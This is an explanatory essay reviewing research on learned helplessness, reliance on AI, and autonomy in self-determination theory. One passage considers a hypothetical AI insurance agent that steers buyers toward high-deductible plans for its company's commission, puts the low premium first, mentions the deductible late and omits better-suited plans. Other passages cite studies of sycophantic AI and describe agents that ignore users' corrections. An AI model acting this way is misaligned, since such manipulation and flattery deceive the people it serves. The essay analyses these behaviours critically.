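In *Learned helplessness at fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed their original theory. They now think that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged adversity, and that animals learn that they have control. On this account, the yoked dogs' partners learned that they could do something, which protected them from the passivity that the yoked dogs showed by default. The original results fit both accounts, because both predict that only the yoked group will fail. Baratta and colleagues review the evidence for the new account, which comes from experiments on rats' brains.

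In these experiments, a rat gets shocks to its tail and can end them by turning a small wheel. A yoked rat gets the same shocks, but its wheel does nothing. Shocks excite the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem, which releases the chemical messenger serotonin into other areas, where it increases fear and inhibits escape. The signals driving this cluster are equally strong in both rats. But in the rat with control, and not in the yoked rat, part of the prefrontal cortex (at the front of the brain) detects that turning the wheel ends the shock and activates cells that quiet the cluster.

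To test this, the researchers silenced the prefrontal area in rats that had control. The rats turned the wheel just as well, but later they were as passive as yoked rats. When the researchers activated the area in yoked rats, those rats later escaped normally despite never having had control. These results are strong evidence that the prefrontal signal causes the protection. The first result also shows that an animal can use control successfully without getting the benefit.

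The same circuit explains immunisation. An experience of control changes the prefrontal cells so that they respond to later shocks, even uncontrollable ones. Rats that had control over shocks at 35 days old were still protected 56 days later. The account also explains why helplessness wears off, since the brainstem cluster stays oversensitive for only a few days. This explanation is less consistent with the early research, because Maier and Seligman reported in 1976 that rats still failed to escape a week after a single session.

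Almost all of this research used male rats. In females, control gave no protection, although they learned to turn the wheel as well as males did. They seemed to learn it as a habit, an automatic response that doesn't depend on tracking what the action achieves. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal area, females relied less on habit and control protected them too. Nobody knows whether men and women differ in the same way. Even in male rats, control doesn't reduce every effect of stress. Stress hormones, for example, rise just as much in rats that can stop the shocks as in rats that can't.

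The reversal changes what the theory predicts when rewards arrive regardless of behavior. The original theory predicted that free food would make animals helpless, as inescapable shock did. In some 1970s experiments that seemed to support this, pigeons that had received food whatever they did were slower to learn to work for it. Critics replied that these birds had learned to stand by the food hopper, although a follow-up designed to meet part of the criticism got the same result. The revised theory treats passivity as a reaction to prolonged unpleasant events, so it gives no reason to expect passivity after rewards. A person whose agent finds a good insurance plan without being asked is more like the pigeons given free food than the dogs given inescapable shocks.

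### Getting control back

Human brain studies support parts of the new account. In *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*, Limbachia, Morrow and colleagues (2021) gave pairs of people identical shocks accompanied by a loud buzzer, and only one person in each pair could stop them. Brain areas involved in anxiety responded less in the people who had control. The researchers found much weaker signs of the extra prefrontal activity expected from the rat research, and they didn't test whether anyone was passive afterwards.

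Wang and Delgado (2021), in *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, measured how often people tried to avoid an unpleasant tone. On each trial, the 22 participants saw a coloured shape that warned of the tone, and they pressed either "avoid" or "give up". Giving up always brought two seconds of the tone, while "avoid" brought silence if it succeeded and four seconds of the tone if it failed. The participants believed that success depended on pressing at the right moment, but at first "avoid" never worked. They chose it on an average of 12.1 of the first 16 trials with the unpleasant tone. When a new shape appeared and "avoid" still failed every time, the average fell to 9.1 of 16. It rose to 14.6 of 16 when a third shape appeared and "avoid" began to work about half the time.

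Control therefore seems to have restored people's willingness to try. But there was no yoked group, and the phases came in the same order for everyone, so part of the rise may have been a response to the new shape. Pressing "avoid" brought silence half the time and four seconds of noise the other half, an average of two seconds, which was the same as giving up. People still went back to "avoid" almost every time, perhaps because they hoped to find the right moment or preferred to have some influence.

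*Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025) suggests teaching people control to treat or prevent depression. This idea follows from the revised theory but is still a hypothesis.

### A strict test

People now use "learned helplessness" for almost any kind of giving up. The experiments justify a much narrower use, in which all three of these conditions hold:

1. The person has been through events they could not control, and the lack of control caused the passivity, rather than the unpleasantness or the effort.
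2. The passivity carries over to a new situation.
3. In the new situation, the person fails to take an action that would work and that they are able to take, or fails to learn from it when it succeeds.

The test applies whichever theory is right, because it describes what happens without explaining why. It is easier to apply to groups than to individuals, because about 5% of dogs failed in the shuttle box without any earlier inescapable shock. One dog's passivity is therefore weak evidence of learned helplessness, and the same is presumably true of one person's.

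Fatigue does not meet the first condition. Someone who has compared insurance plans all evening may stop with twenty still unread, but they would be just as tired if the evening had gone well. The yoked design rules out fatigue as an explanation by giving both groups equally unpleasant experiences. A simple way to check for fatigue is to see whether the person picks up the list again after a night's rest.

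A person who lacks the skill to work out what a plan would cost them, and so doesn't try, doesn't meet the third condition, because trying wouldn't work for them. This test is stricter than the 1978 theory, under which the failing student is helpless even if he really can't pass. Under the stricter test, he is helpless only if he also stops trying in courses he could pass. Helplessness and lack of skill can be hard to tell apart from outside, because a person who has stopped trying also stops acquiring skill.

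A correct belief that effort is useless also doesn't meet the third condition. The father of the child with leukaemia is right that nothing he does will cure it, so he isn't missing a way out when he gives up the search for a cure. He would meet the condition if he later ignored a treatable illness in another child. Most of Wang and Delgado's participants don't meet it for the same reason. While "avoid" never worked, pressing "give up" halved the noise, so those who gave up were making the better choice. Nearly all of them started trying again once trying could succeed. One of the 22 participants kept giving up even then, and only that participant's behaviour looked like learned helplessness.

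## Does relying on AI produce learned helplessness?

In the experiments so far, helplessness followed events that people and animals could not control. Some researchers now argue that AI can cause it in almost the opposite way, by giving people good results so easily that they stop trying. For example, a student who gets good marks by having a chatbot write every essay may come to feel that their own work makes no difference, and then give up in an exam they could pass. The argument has four premises:

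1. Using AI weakens the link between a person's effort and the result.
2. The person comes to believe that their effort makes little difference.
3. The belief spreads to other tasks.
4. The person stops trying in situations where trying would work.

Under the strict test, a person is helpless only if all four conditions are true. Someone who correctly believes that their effort adds nothing while a chatbot is doing the work doesn't meet the test, because they aren't overlooking a way to improve the result.

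### What people believe about their effort

Relying on AI does weaken the link between effort and results. Suppose students solve a fraction problem 77% of the time when they work at it and never when they don't, so the ΔP of effort is 0.77. If they have a chatbot that answers correctly on request, they get every problem right whether or not they work at it, and the ΔP of effort falls to 0. But they still control whether they get an answer, because they get one when they ask and not otherwise. Asking is easier than working at the problem, and it gives the students an action that works, which the yoked dogs didn't have.

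Effort can also seem less worthwhile when people compare their results with those of others. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), a study of introductory programming students, one student complained that people who used AI could get higher grades with less work. The student had noticed that effort brought less reward than before, which is different from believing that it brought none.

It is less clear that people come to believe their effort makes no difference, because many studies measure people's confidence in their own ability instead. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that people felt less committed to goals an AI had written for them and less capable of reaching them. They also felt less ownership of the goals, and this effect was about 55% larger among people with low general self-efficacy. In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), 270 students described taking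 less initiative and relying more on AI, and many worried about how far this had gone. But someone who thinks "I can't do this without AI" may still expect effort to pay off once they have learned the skill.

Other people feel more in control with AI. Most of the daily users whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed said so. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), 21 people who used chatbots for emotional support described steering the conversation and judging the replies for themselves. A randomised trial, *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (2025), found that students felt more in control of their learning with an AI lecturer, which taught from a human lecturer's scripts. The review *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) warns that students who hand over planning and checking may feel less in control,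 but it also cites a study in which frequent users felt more confident while becoming more dependent.

There is even less evidence that a belief formed while using AI spreads to other tasks. One young adult in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) said they could not start projects without first brainstorming with AI. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), a small pilot with Korean-speaking undergraduates, found that participants felt anxious and uncertain when the researchers reduced the AI's help with writing. Both cases involved the kind of work AI had been doing for people, and neither study tested whether they also gave up on unrelated tasks, such as disputing a medical bill by phone.

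### Three experiments on giving up

The evidence that people stop trying is stronger. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants did 12 increasingly difficult fraction problems. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI, and both groups did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they solved.

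On the last three problems, the AI group solved fewer and skipped more than the control group. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

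The second experiment fixed this by screening everyone on three easy problems before anyone had AI. The control group also got a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared at the same point as the AI. This ruled out the possibility that people were discouraged just by losing a sidebar. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was not significant (p = 0.24). The third experiment used reading comprehension questions, and both differences were significant.

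| Last three problems | Solved (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) | Correct when attempted (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people after exclusions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
| Fractions with a pretest, 585 people | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

The last column shows the number of problems solved divided by the number not skipped. Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, said that people without the AI were "also not willing to try", according to Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains*. That overstates the results, because the AI groups still tried 80%, 90% and 92% of the problems.

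In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group how they had used it. The 61% who had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference doesn't show that asking for answers made people do worse. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the AI, solved 89%, compared with the control group's 77%. Having an AI sidebar and not using it doesn't improve anyone's skill with fractions, so these people were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though the easy pretest hadn't shown it. Those who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less motivated.

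The experiments are good evidence that brief AI help can hurt later work, and weaker evidence that it makes people give up. They don't show learned helplessness. The AI users hadn't experienced anything they couldn't control, and the final problems were the same kind of work and came only minutes later, so the experiments can't show whether giving up would last or carry over to other kinds of work.

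### Other reasons to give up

Lack of practice explains part of the result. Even on problems they attempted, the AI groups got fewer right in all three experiments. People who copy an answer practise less. In both fraction experiments, one of the last three problems also repeated an earlier one that the control group had worked on alone. Liu and colleagues add that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do, and so may quit sooner.

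Their other explanation is contrast. After a run of instant answers, a problem that takes a minute feels like more work. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in personal relationships, with AI that readily agreed with its users making dealing with other people feel harder across five studies of 3,075 people. Someone affected by contrast may still believe that trying would work but find it more tiring. If contrast is the cause, people should also skip more problems after easy help from a calculator or a friend, and the effect should fade as they get used to working alone.

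Participants may also have decided that the problems deserved less effort. The experimenters had encouraged them to use the AI and paid them the same regardless of how well they did. After being told that it was fine to let the AI do a dozen fraction problems, a participant could reasonably decide that the last three didn't matter much.

Outside the laboratory, people often don't need to do a task themselves because the AI will still be available later. If an AI insurance agent goes offline for an hour, a customer who doesn't start reading all 100 plans is probably waiting for it to come back. Young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* mentioned using chatbots to get through repetitive work quickly, which is a sensible reason to rely on them. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that people sometimes misjudge when AI saves them time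 on tasks that take under five minutes. But people can overestimate how convenient AI is without thinking their own effort is useless.

### Surveys of students

Cui and Khan (2026), in *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education*, measured helplessness directly in a survey of 457 students at six Chinese universities. The survey included questions about dependency, such as whether AI had become an indispensable part of how a student thinks, and about helplessness, such as whether a student studied hard without getting better results. More dependent students reported more helplessness (r = 0.58, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), and more helpless students enjoyed learning less (r = −0.51). Cui and Khan propose that dependency leads to helplessness, which reduces motivation, and that students can become helpless through repeated success with AI.

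The correlations fit this order. If dependency affects motivation only through helplessness, the correlation between dependency and motivation should be roughly the product of their correlations with helplessness, which is 0.58 × −0.51 = −0.30. The actual figure is −0.28. But we would expect the same product if students who don't enjoy studying became helpless and then leaned on AI, or if helplessness came first and caused both the dependency and the low motivation. Surveying students only once isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and Cui and Khan acknowledge that unmotivated students may turn to AI to cope.

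Ayyildiz (2026), in *Academic self-perceptions and AI use among health professions students*, assumed that helplessness leads to AI use. In the survey of 650 students in Türkiye, those who doubted their academic ability felt more helpless, the more helpless felt lonelier, and both groups used AI more. The correlation between helplessness and AI use was 0.34, and the results supported all the study's hypotheses. Yilmaz (2026), in *The psychological mechanisms and behavioral determinants of academic integrity*, also put helplessness first. Among 1,045 students, it predicted a tendency to cheat, which predicted cheating with AI. Models that put AI use first can also fit, because both kinds rest on the same sort of correlation. A hard course or a bad teacher could also make students feel helpless and lead them to use a chatbot.

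Following the same students over time would help show whether reliance on AI or helplessness came first, but these surveys have other problems. None of them tested whether students would try to solve a problem that they were able to solve. The statement about studying hard without improving describes effort that fails, which is the traditional route to helplessness, so a student who gets good marks without effort might well disagree with it.

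Cui and Khan estimated that the link from AI dependency through helplessness to low motivation was only about a quarter weaker among students with high AI literacy than among those with low literacy. That difference is too small to support their conclusion that students who understand AI well won't become helpless even if they depend on it heavily.

### Can success make people helpless?

The claim that success causes helplessness relies on the original theory, which predicts passivity when people can't influence outcomes, whether those outcomes are good or bad. The revised theory ties passivity to unpleasant events, so it gives no reason to expect helplessness after a good mark earned with a chatbot. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) argues for testing rival accounts where they predict different results, and effortless success would be one such case.

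The revised theory also suggests that people whom AI rescues from every difficulty may have less protection when something goes badly wrong, because they get less experience of being in control. Rats that had controlled one set of shocks were protected when later shocks were uncontrollable. But missing that experience wouldn't be enough to make people passive. The unshocked dogs had no practice controlling shocks in the hammock, but they learned to escape as readily as the dogs that did.

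*Causal inference and learned helplessness* (2026) supports the original theory. Participants tried to influence variables that changed in real time, while the researchers varied how much control they had and how often rewards came. Low control made people behave helplessly no matter how often they were rewarded, so good results may not protect someone who lacks control. This finding still doesn't fit a student using a chatbot very well, because the student can get help by asking for it. It better fits someone using an AI insurance agent that finds everyone a good plan but ignores what they ask for.

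### Systems that ignore corrections

Victor Yocco, who researches how people use software at work, separately claims in UXmatters' *Learned Helplessness in AI-Assisted Work* (2026) that users stop correcting an AI system if it keeps returning to its original recommendation each time the same situation comes up. He says this happens after three or four rounds. For example, an insurance customer might tell the AI agent every autumn to keep their current doctor and still get a plan that leaves the doctor out.

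This is closer to the original experiments than easy success is, because the customer has tried repeatedly and failed. But if the agent ignores corrections, the ΔP of correcting it is zero and the customer is right to stop. Stopping becomes learned helplessness if the customer also doesn't correct a different agent that would respond to corrections, or the same agent after the company has fixed it.

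Yocco bases the claim on interviews and observation and gives no figures, so it is hard to know how common the problem is. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) offers some evidence that people react to failure in this way at first. It found that people put off using a digital assistant, or used it less, after unhelpful replies. Over a longer period, though, users learned what the assistant could do and reworded their requests to suit it, whereas helpless people stop looking for something that works. People who keep trying can still feel less in control. One participant in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of creative AI tools, said this happened when a tool still got the request wrong after several attempts.

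Yocco recommends that companies watch for users who make fewer corrections even though the system hasn't become more accurate. That is a useful warning sign, but users also make fewer corrections when they are busy or never cared much about the errors. A company could learn more by making corrections work for a randomly chosen half of its users, showing them the effect, and counting how many start correcting again. In Wang and Delgado's experiment, nearly everyone went back to "avoid" once it began to work.

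The proposed remedy is to show people what their corrections changed. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) suggests that people's sense of agency may depend on seeing their input alter what a system produces. But Yocco says that seeing one's influence matters more than how large it is, and this claim could encourage placebo controls, which seem to respond but change nothing. For example, customers who are told "we have recorded your preference" might keep correcting an insurance agent for years, even though they never get their doctor back.

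### A yoked experiment with AI

A version of the yoked design could show whether using AI makes people helpless. Participants would plan a series of holidays for fictional families, following written briefs, in three randomly assigned groups:

- In the steering group, people tell an AI what to change, and it changes the plan.
- In the yoked group, each person gets the plans that a partner in the steering group got, whatever they type.
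- In the third group, people write the plans without AI.

Everyone would then move to a different task, such as furnishing a flat, with a new AI that follows instructions but starts with a poor layout. The researchers would count how many people try to improve the layout and measure how quickly they learn that their instructions work. Participants would also get some solvable puzzles to do alone.

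If lack of control makes people helpless, the yoked group should give the new AI fewer useful instructions than either of the other groups. If people instead give up because they have lost practice or because the puzzles seem harder after easy help, both AI groups should give up on the puzzles more often than the third group, and about equally often, since both received the same plans. A slow start by the yoked group would be weak evidence of helplessness, because people who have just used one unresponsive AI have some reason to expect another. It would be stronger evidence if they tried an instruction, saw it work and still stopped giving instructions.

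The experiment could also test whether success makes people helpless. Half of the pairs would get excellent plans and the other half poor ones. The original theory predicts that yoked participants will become passive in both cases, while the revised theory predicts passivity only if the experience was unpleasant enough, which is more likely with poor plans.

The yoked condition would be hard to design. Someone who asks for a beach and gets a mountain hike will be annoyed however good the hike is, so the briefs would need to specify most of what the family wants. The experimenters would also have to tell the yoked participants that they can influence the plans, because students in the 1970s experiments who merely listened to noise didn't become passive. This is a deception, which the experimenters would need to explain afterwards. They should also retest people a few days later, because the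 dogs' passivity after a single session disappeared within 48 hours.

The researchers would need about 215 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the difference in skipping in the first fraction experiment. They would need nearly 1,600 per group if the effect were as small as the one in the second experiment.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether using an AI that people can't control makes them stop trying in a new situation. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) comes closest. Its 116 participants played a cooperative game with AI partners. They could set how one partner behaved, while another had fixed behaviour and a third had settings they couldn't see. Most preferred the partner they could control, but the experiment didn't test whether playing with the others made them give up in a different task.

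## Autonomy in self-determination theory

Theories of helplessness ask whether people believe that acting will work. Self-determination theory asks why people act and how willingly they do it. Its founders are Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, two psychologists at the University of Rochester. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, argue that everyone has three basic psychological needs:

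- Autonomy is the need to act willingly and in line with one's own values.
- Competence is the need to feel capable and effective.
- Relatedness is the need to feel connected to other people.

Deci and Ryan call something a need only if people do well when it is met and badly when it isn't, as plants do with water. They hold that people do badly when any of three needs (autonomy, competence and relatedness) goes unmet, even if they say they don't care about it. A desire for power or wealth doesn't qualify, because plenty of people are healthy without either. Meeting one need also doesn't make up for neglecting another. Someone who gladly lets an AI agent answer messages from friends is acting autonomously, but may come to feel less close to those friends.

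### From pressure to endorsement

The theory ranks reasons for acting by how fully the person endorses them. Suppose five people each spend an evening comparing health insurance plans:

- Ana does it because her employer will charge her a fee if she doesn't (external regulation).
- Ben would feel guilty if he left it to the last minute (introjection).
- Carla finds it dull but thinks it important to protect her family from large bills (identification).
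- Dev sees it as part of being the careful person he wants to be (integration).
- Eve enjoys comparing plans (intrinsic motivation).

Ana's and Ben's motivation is "controlled", while the other three have autonomous motivation, even though Carla and Dev don't enjoy the task at all. Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018) write in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* that reasons like Carla's and Dev's do about as much for well-being as enjoyment does when people fully endorse them.

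Adding a reason to act can even make people less willing. Peters and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 128 studies in which rewards for doing a task, finishing it or doing it well reduced intrinsic motivation. Positive feedback increased it and made people more likely to choose the task freely. Rewards can only reduce interest that already exists, so a cash bonus could lower Eve's intrinsic motivation more than Carla's.

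### Independence, control and number of options

In self-determination theory, autonomy means acting willingly, though people often use the word to mean doing things alone. *Autonomy in adolescence* (Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste, 2024) describes how researchers on teenagers first understood autonomy as independence from parents and later had to separate independence from willingness. A teenager who asks her mother's advice because she values it is acting autonomously. Another may make every decision himself only because nobody at home will help, so he is independent without having chosen to be.

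In self-determination theory, autonomy means endorsing one's own actions, not acting independently, so it may matter outside individualist cultures too. *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003) tested this with 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States, and found that autonomy was associated with well-being across these cultures. Chen, Vansteenkiste and Beyers (2013) distinguished independent decision-making from self-endorsement among Chinese adolescents, and their results didn't depend on how collectivist each adolescent was. These findings are correlations, which may arise because happier people find more to endorse in their lives.

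Technology designers make the same mistake about independence. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), a review of assistive technology for disabled people, found that many tools meant to provide autonomy left users acting to satisfy clinicians, insurers or institutions. But some people who used a communication device with a partner they had chosen kept both their autonomy and their connection to others.

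Autonomy also differs from control over outcomes. An airline passenger who flies willingly is acting autonomously, even though he has no influence on the landing (ΔP is zero). A cashier held at gunpoint has full control over whether the safe opens but almost no autonomy.

Autonomy depends on whether a person acts willingly, not on how many options they have. Someone can wholeheartedly endorse the only health plan that covers their doctor, or resent having to pick from 100 plans. Peters and colleagues recommend offering meaningful choices because these support autonomy, but people can have such choices and still not act willingly.

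### Three people who delegate

Peters and colleagues state that people can willingly give up control, so in self-determination theory a person who hates tax forms and gladly hands them to an AI agent is acting autonomously. Someone who hands over the same forms out of shame at not understanding them is not acting autonomously, even though the agent does the same work.

A manager orders an office worker to use an AI agent. If the worker complies only to avoid trouble, her motivation is external, but the company won't see this in its usage figures because she uses the agent as often as an enthusiast would. She can still act autonomously under the order if she comes to endorse using the agent, which may happen if the manager explains that it catches billing errors that hurt patients. Either way, she may keep full decision authority over the bills, because the manager has chosen her tool without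 dictating her conclusions.

The theory is harder to apply when an AI agent steers someone who is buying insurance. Suppose the company behind the agent earns more from high-deductible plans, and the buyer starts with no firm view. The agent puts the low monthly premium first, mentions the deductible late and leaves out two plans that would suit the buyer better. The buyer reads everything on the screen, decides that a low premium is what matters and gladly approves the plan. *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006) defines the opposite of autonomy as regulation without self-endorsement, but this buyer fully endorses the choice that the agent steered them toward.

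Philosophers have long objected that people can endorse what somebody led them to want. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If endorsement is enough for autonomy, a company can make its customers autonomous by changing what they want, which may be cheaper than giving them what they wanted before.

The best defense of the theory is that autonomy takes more than feeling willing. Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) describe people who act autonomously as engaging willingly "with awareness and congruence", but the buyer doesn't know about the commission or the missing plans. Deci and Ryan could add that unmet needs harm people whatever they claim to value, so a contented buyer may still be worse off.

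The point about harm doesn't help much here, because the company will have made the choice even if the buyer stays healthy all year and never has to pay the deductible. The point about awareness is stronger, but the buyer can know their own values well and know nothing about how the agent ranks plans. If autonomy also requires knowing how the agent ranks plans, researchers can't establish it by asking people how willing they feel.

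Ruling out all influence would also be too strict. A buyer whose sister, a nurse, talks them into a low deductible has also changed their mind because of someone else. The philosopher John Christman proposed asking whether people would have resisted the way they came to a preference if they had paid attention to it. The buyer would probably object if they learned about the commission, but not if they learned why their sister prefers low deductibles. Christman's test fits self-determination theory, but it brings in information and real alternatives, which are conditions of decision authority. Unnoticed steering therefore needs a separate test from the one for pressure.

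### What people want to keep

Whether handing over a task is autonomous depends on the person, so it helps to ask people what they would hand over. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person rated nine of 45 scenarios, one chosen at random from each of nine areas of life. They rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

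Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. Personal finance, the area closest to buying insurance, averaged 2.07, but people disagreed about it. They gave the AI the entire task in 17% of answers and none of it in 19%.

People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. Each extra point of worry on a five-point scale went with a drop of 0.077 points in desired automation, so the most worried people wanted about 0.3 points less than the least worried, other things being equal. Each extra point of trust in the AI went with an increase of 0.47 points. Much of the reluctance therefore seems to be about whether the AI would do a good job, although trust and desired automation may both reflect a general liking for the idea.

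Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep oversight or the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. But only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable written answers explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval, override or the final decision. In 66%, people asked the AI to help or work alongside them, and in 48% they asked it to carry out the task; 26% included both requests. Participants were asked how the AI should do the task, so some may have assumed they would have a veto and not mentioned it. Still, the survey is better evidence that people want to be involved than that they want to approve everything. The control premium is stronger evidence that people value deciding, because participants gave up money to do it.

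Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked a similar question about paid work. They had 1,500 American workers rate how much human involvement they wanted in 844 tasks across 104 occupations, on a scale from H1 (the AI does the task alone) to H5 (the AI can't function without continuous human involvement). The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common answer in 47 occupations. AI experts rated the same tasks by how much human involvement was technically necessary. Workers gave a higher level than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower level on about a quarter.

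Shao and colleagues call the workers' ratings "desired" levels, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who wants to hand off a report but expects the AI to do it badly would choose a high level. Some of the gap between workers and experts may therefore be a disagreement about how good AI is. The experts were also judging the AI of early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

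The survey also asked separately how much people wanted the AI to do a task for them, which is a better guide to what they want. Workers leaned towards automation on 46% of tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work. They were less keen on automating tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28), and in arts, design and media the figure was only 17%. This fits self-determination theory, which predicts that people will want to keep work they find interesting or important and will gladly hand over much of the rest.

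### Motivation after working with AI

Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues tested what happens to motivation when people go back to working without AI. In four experiments, more than 3,500 people did office tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did a different task alone, while others did both alone (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). Performance reviews written with ChatGPT were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone.

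According to the researchers' summary, which the American Association for Physician Leadership republished, when people who had used AI moved on to the unaided task, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Motivation and boredom changed little among people who had worked alone from the start.

A percentage change in a rating is hard to interpret because it depends on where the scale starts and what people's initial ratings were. On a scale from 1 to 7, a fall from 4.5 to 4.0 is an 11% drop, and a rise from 2.5 to 3.0 is a 20% increase. The effects on boredom and motivation could therefore both be half a point, and whether that is a large effect depends on how much people's ratings vary.

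The researchers suggest that AI weakens people's connection to their work by making them feel less in charge of it. But they also found that people's sense of control returned when they went back to working alone, which is when their motivation fell. The contrast effect that may have made people skip fraction problems after using AI explains this timing more simply, though a loss of control during the first task could have had a delayed effect.

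Students' accounts of using AI suggest an unmet need. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students who had let AI make decisions for them called their work empty and hollow. One said that nobody in the group felt they knew more than the AI did. The study interprets this as a loss of both autonomy and competence. Students in *Why Put in This Much Effort?* also felt less accomplished after using AI, although one thought they would still feel accomplished if they used it only a little. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that a passive role in early creative work can reduce satisfaction, and that stronger writers may suffer more from being left out.

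People can also put in less effort even when their psychological needs are met. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with professional illustrators. AI helped them produce a decent picture quickly, but further work improved it much less than usual, and many stopped early to save time. Stopping was sensible given how little an extra hour would achieve, even though the final pictures were worse.

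Other studies find no loss of motivation, and some find a gain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which ChatGPT improved students' essays with no detectable effect on intrinsic motivation. With 117 participants, however, even an experiment with two equal groups would reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, cites several studies in which language learners became more motivated with AI support. These findings are compatible with the office experiments, which measured motivation after participants no longer had the AI. A person may enjoy choosing insurance with an AI agent and then find handling a dental claim without it more tiresome than before.

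Heavy AI use may also go with a change in people's kind of motivation. In *Validating the AIM–N*, which tested a questionnaire for students, those who used AI more were more likely to find coursework pointless and to do it because of deadlines or pressure (standardised effects of about 0.3). They valued learning no less than other students. Using AI might make coursework seem pointless, but students whose coursework is pointless also have a good reason to give it to an AI.

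### From the interface to the rest of life

An agent can satisfy a need in one part of a person's life and frustrate it in another. Peters and colleagues built a model called METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience) to keep track of this. It applies the three needs in six "spheres", and the researchers adapted or recommended questionnaires for each. For the insurance agent, the spheres would look like this:

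| Sphere | What to find out | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Did the person want to use the agent, or did an employer insist? | A questionnaire on reasons for adopting a technology (ACTA) |
| Interface | Does the approval screen feel clear and free of pressure? | TENS-Interface |
| Task | Do people feel willing and capable when they compare plans with the agent? | TENS-Task |
| Behaviour | Do they feel more capable of managing their healthcare costs? | An existing needs questionnaire, adapted to the subject |
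| Life | Does the agent leave them freer and more capable overall? | TENS-Life |
| Society | What happens to people who don't use it, such as brokers who lose work? | Surveys of the population's well-being |

TENS stands for Technology-based Experience of Need Satisfaction, except in TENS-Life, which covers a technology's effects on needs in life as a whole. Separating the spheres helps explain how a product can be both pleasant and harmful. A game may satisfy every need while someone plays it and still crowd out their friendships. Peters and colleagues also describe a person who masters a calendar app but feels overwhelmed by seeing every commitment on one screen.

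Peters and colleagues presented the questionnaires as first versions that needed more validation. *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education* later found that need satisfaction at the interface and task levels predicted students' engagement, learning and well-being. This finding supports using the scales to find out how people experience a product.

The scales can't show whether the experience is accurate. A buyer whose slider is disconnected could give the same high ratings as one whose slider works, and so could the buyer the agent steered towards a high deductible. People also can't report frustration about a plan they never heard of. TENS-Life includes a question about whether people spend more time on a technology than they feel they should. This is a sensible way to detect an addictive app, but an agent that takes over too many decisions may need only a few seconds of the person's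 time each year.

Another weakness of motivation ratings is that people may call a task interesting and then avoid it. Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*, registered an experiment that addresses this. They pair participants with a human or an AI co-worker, ask how far the work met participants' three needs and how much they enjoyed it, and then test whether participants will do the task again without pay.

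## The feeling of having caused an outcome

Questionnaires about needs and motivation ask people to rate an experience afterwards. Some psychologists have tried to measure one part of the experience, the sense of agency, without asking about it, by using small errors in how people judge time. If the method worked for people using AI agents, a company could learn how much its agent can take over before customers stop feeling that they caused the result.

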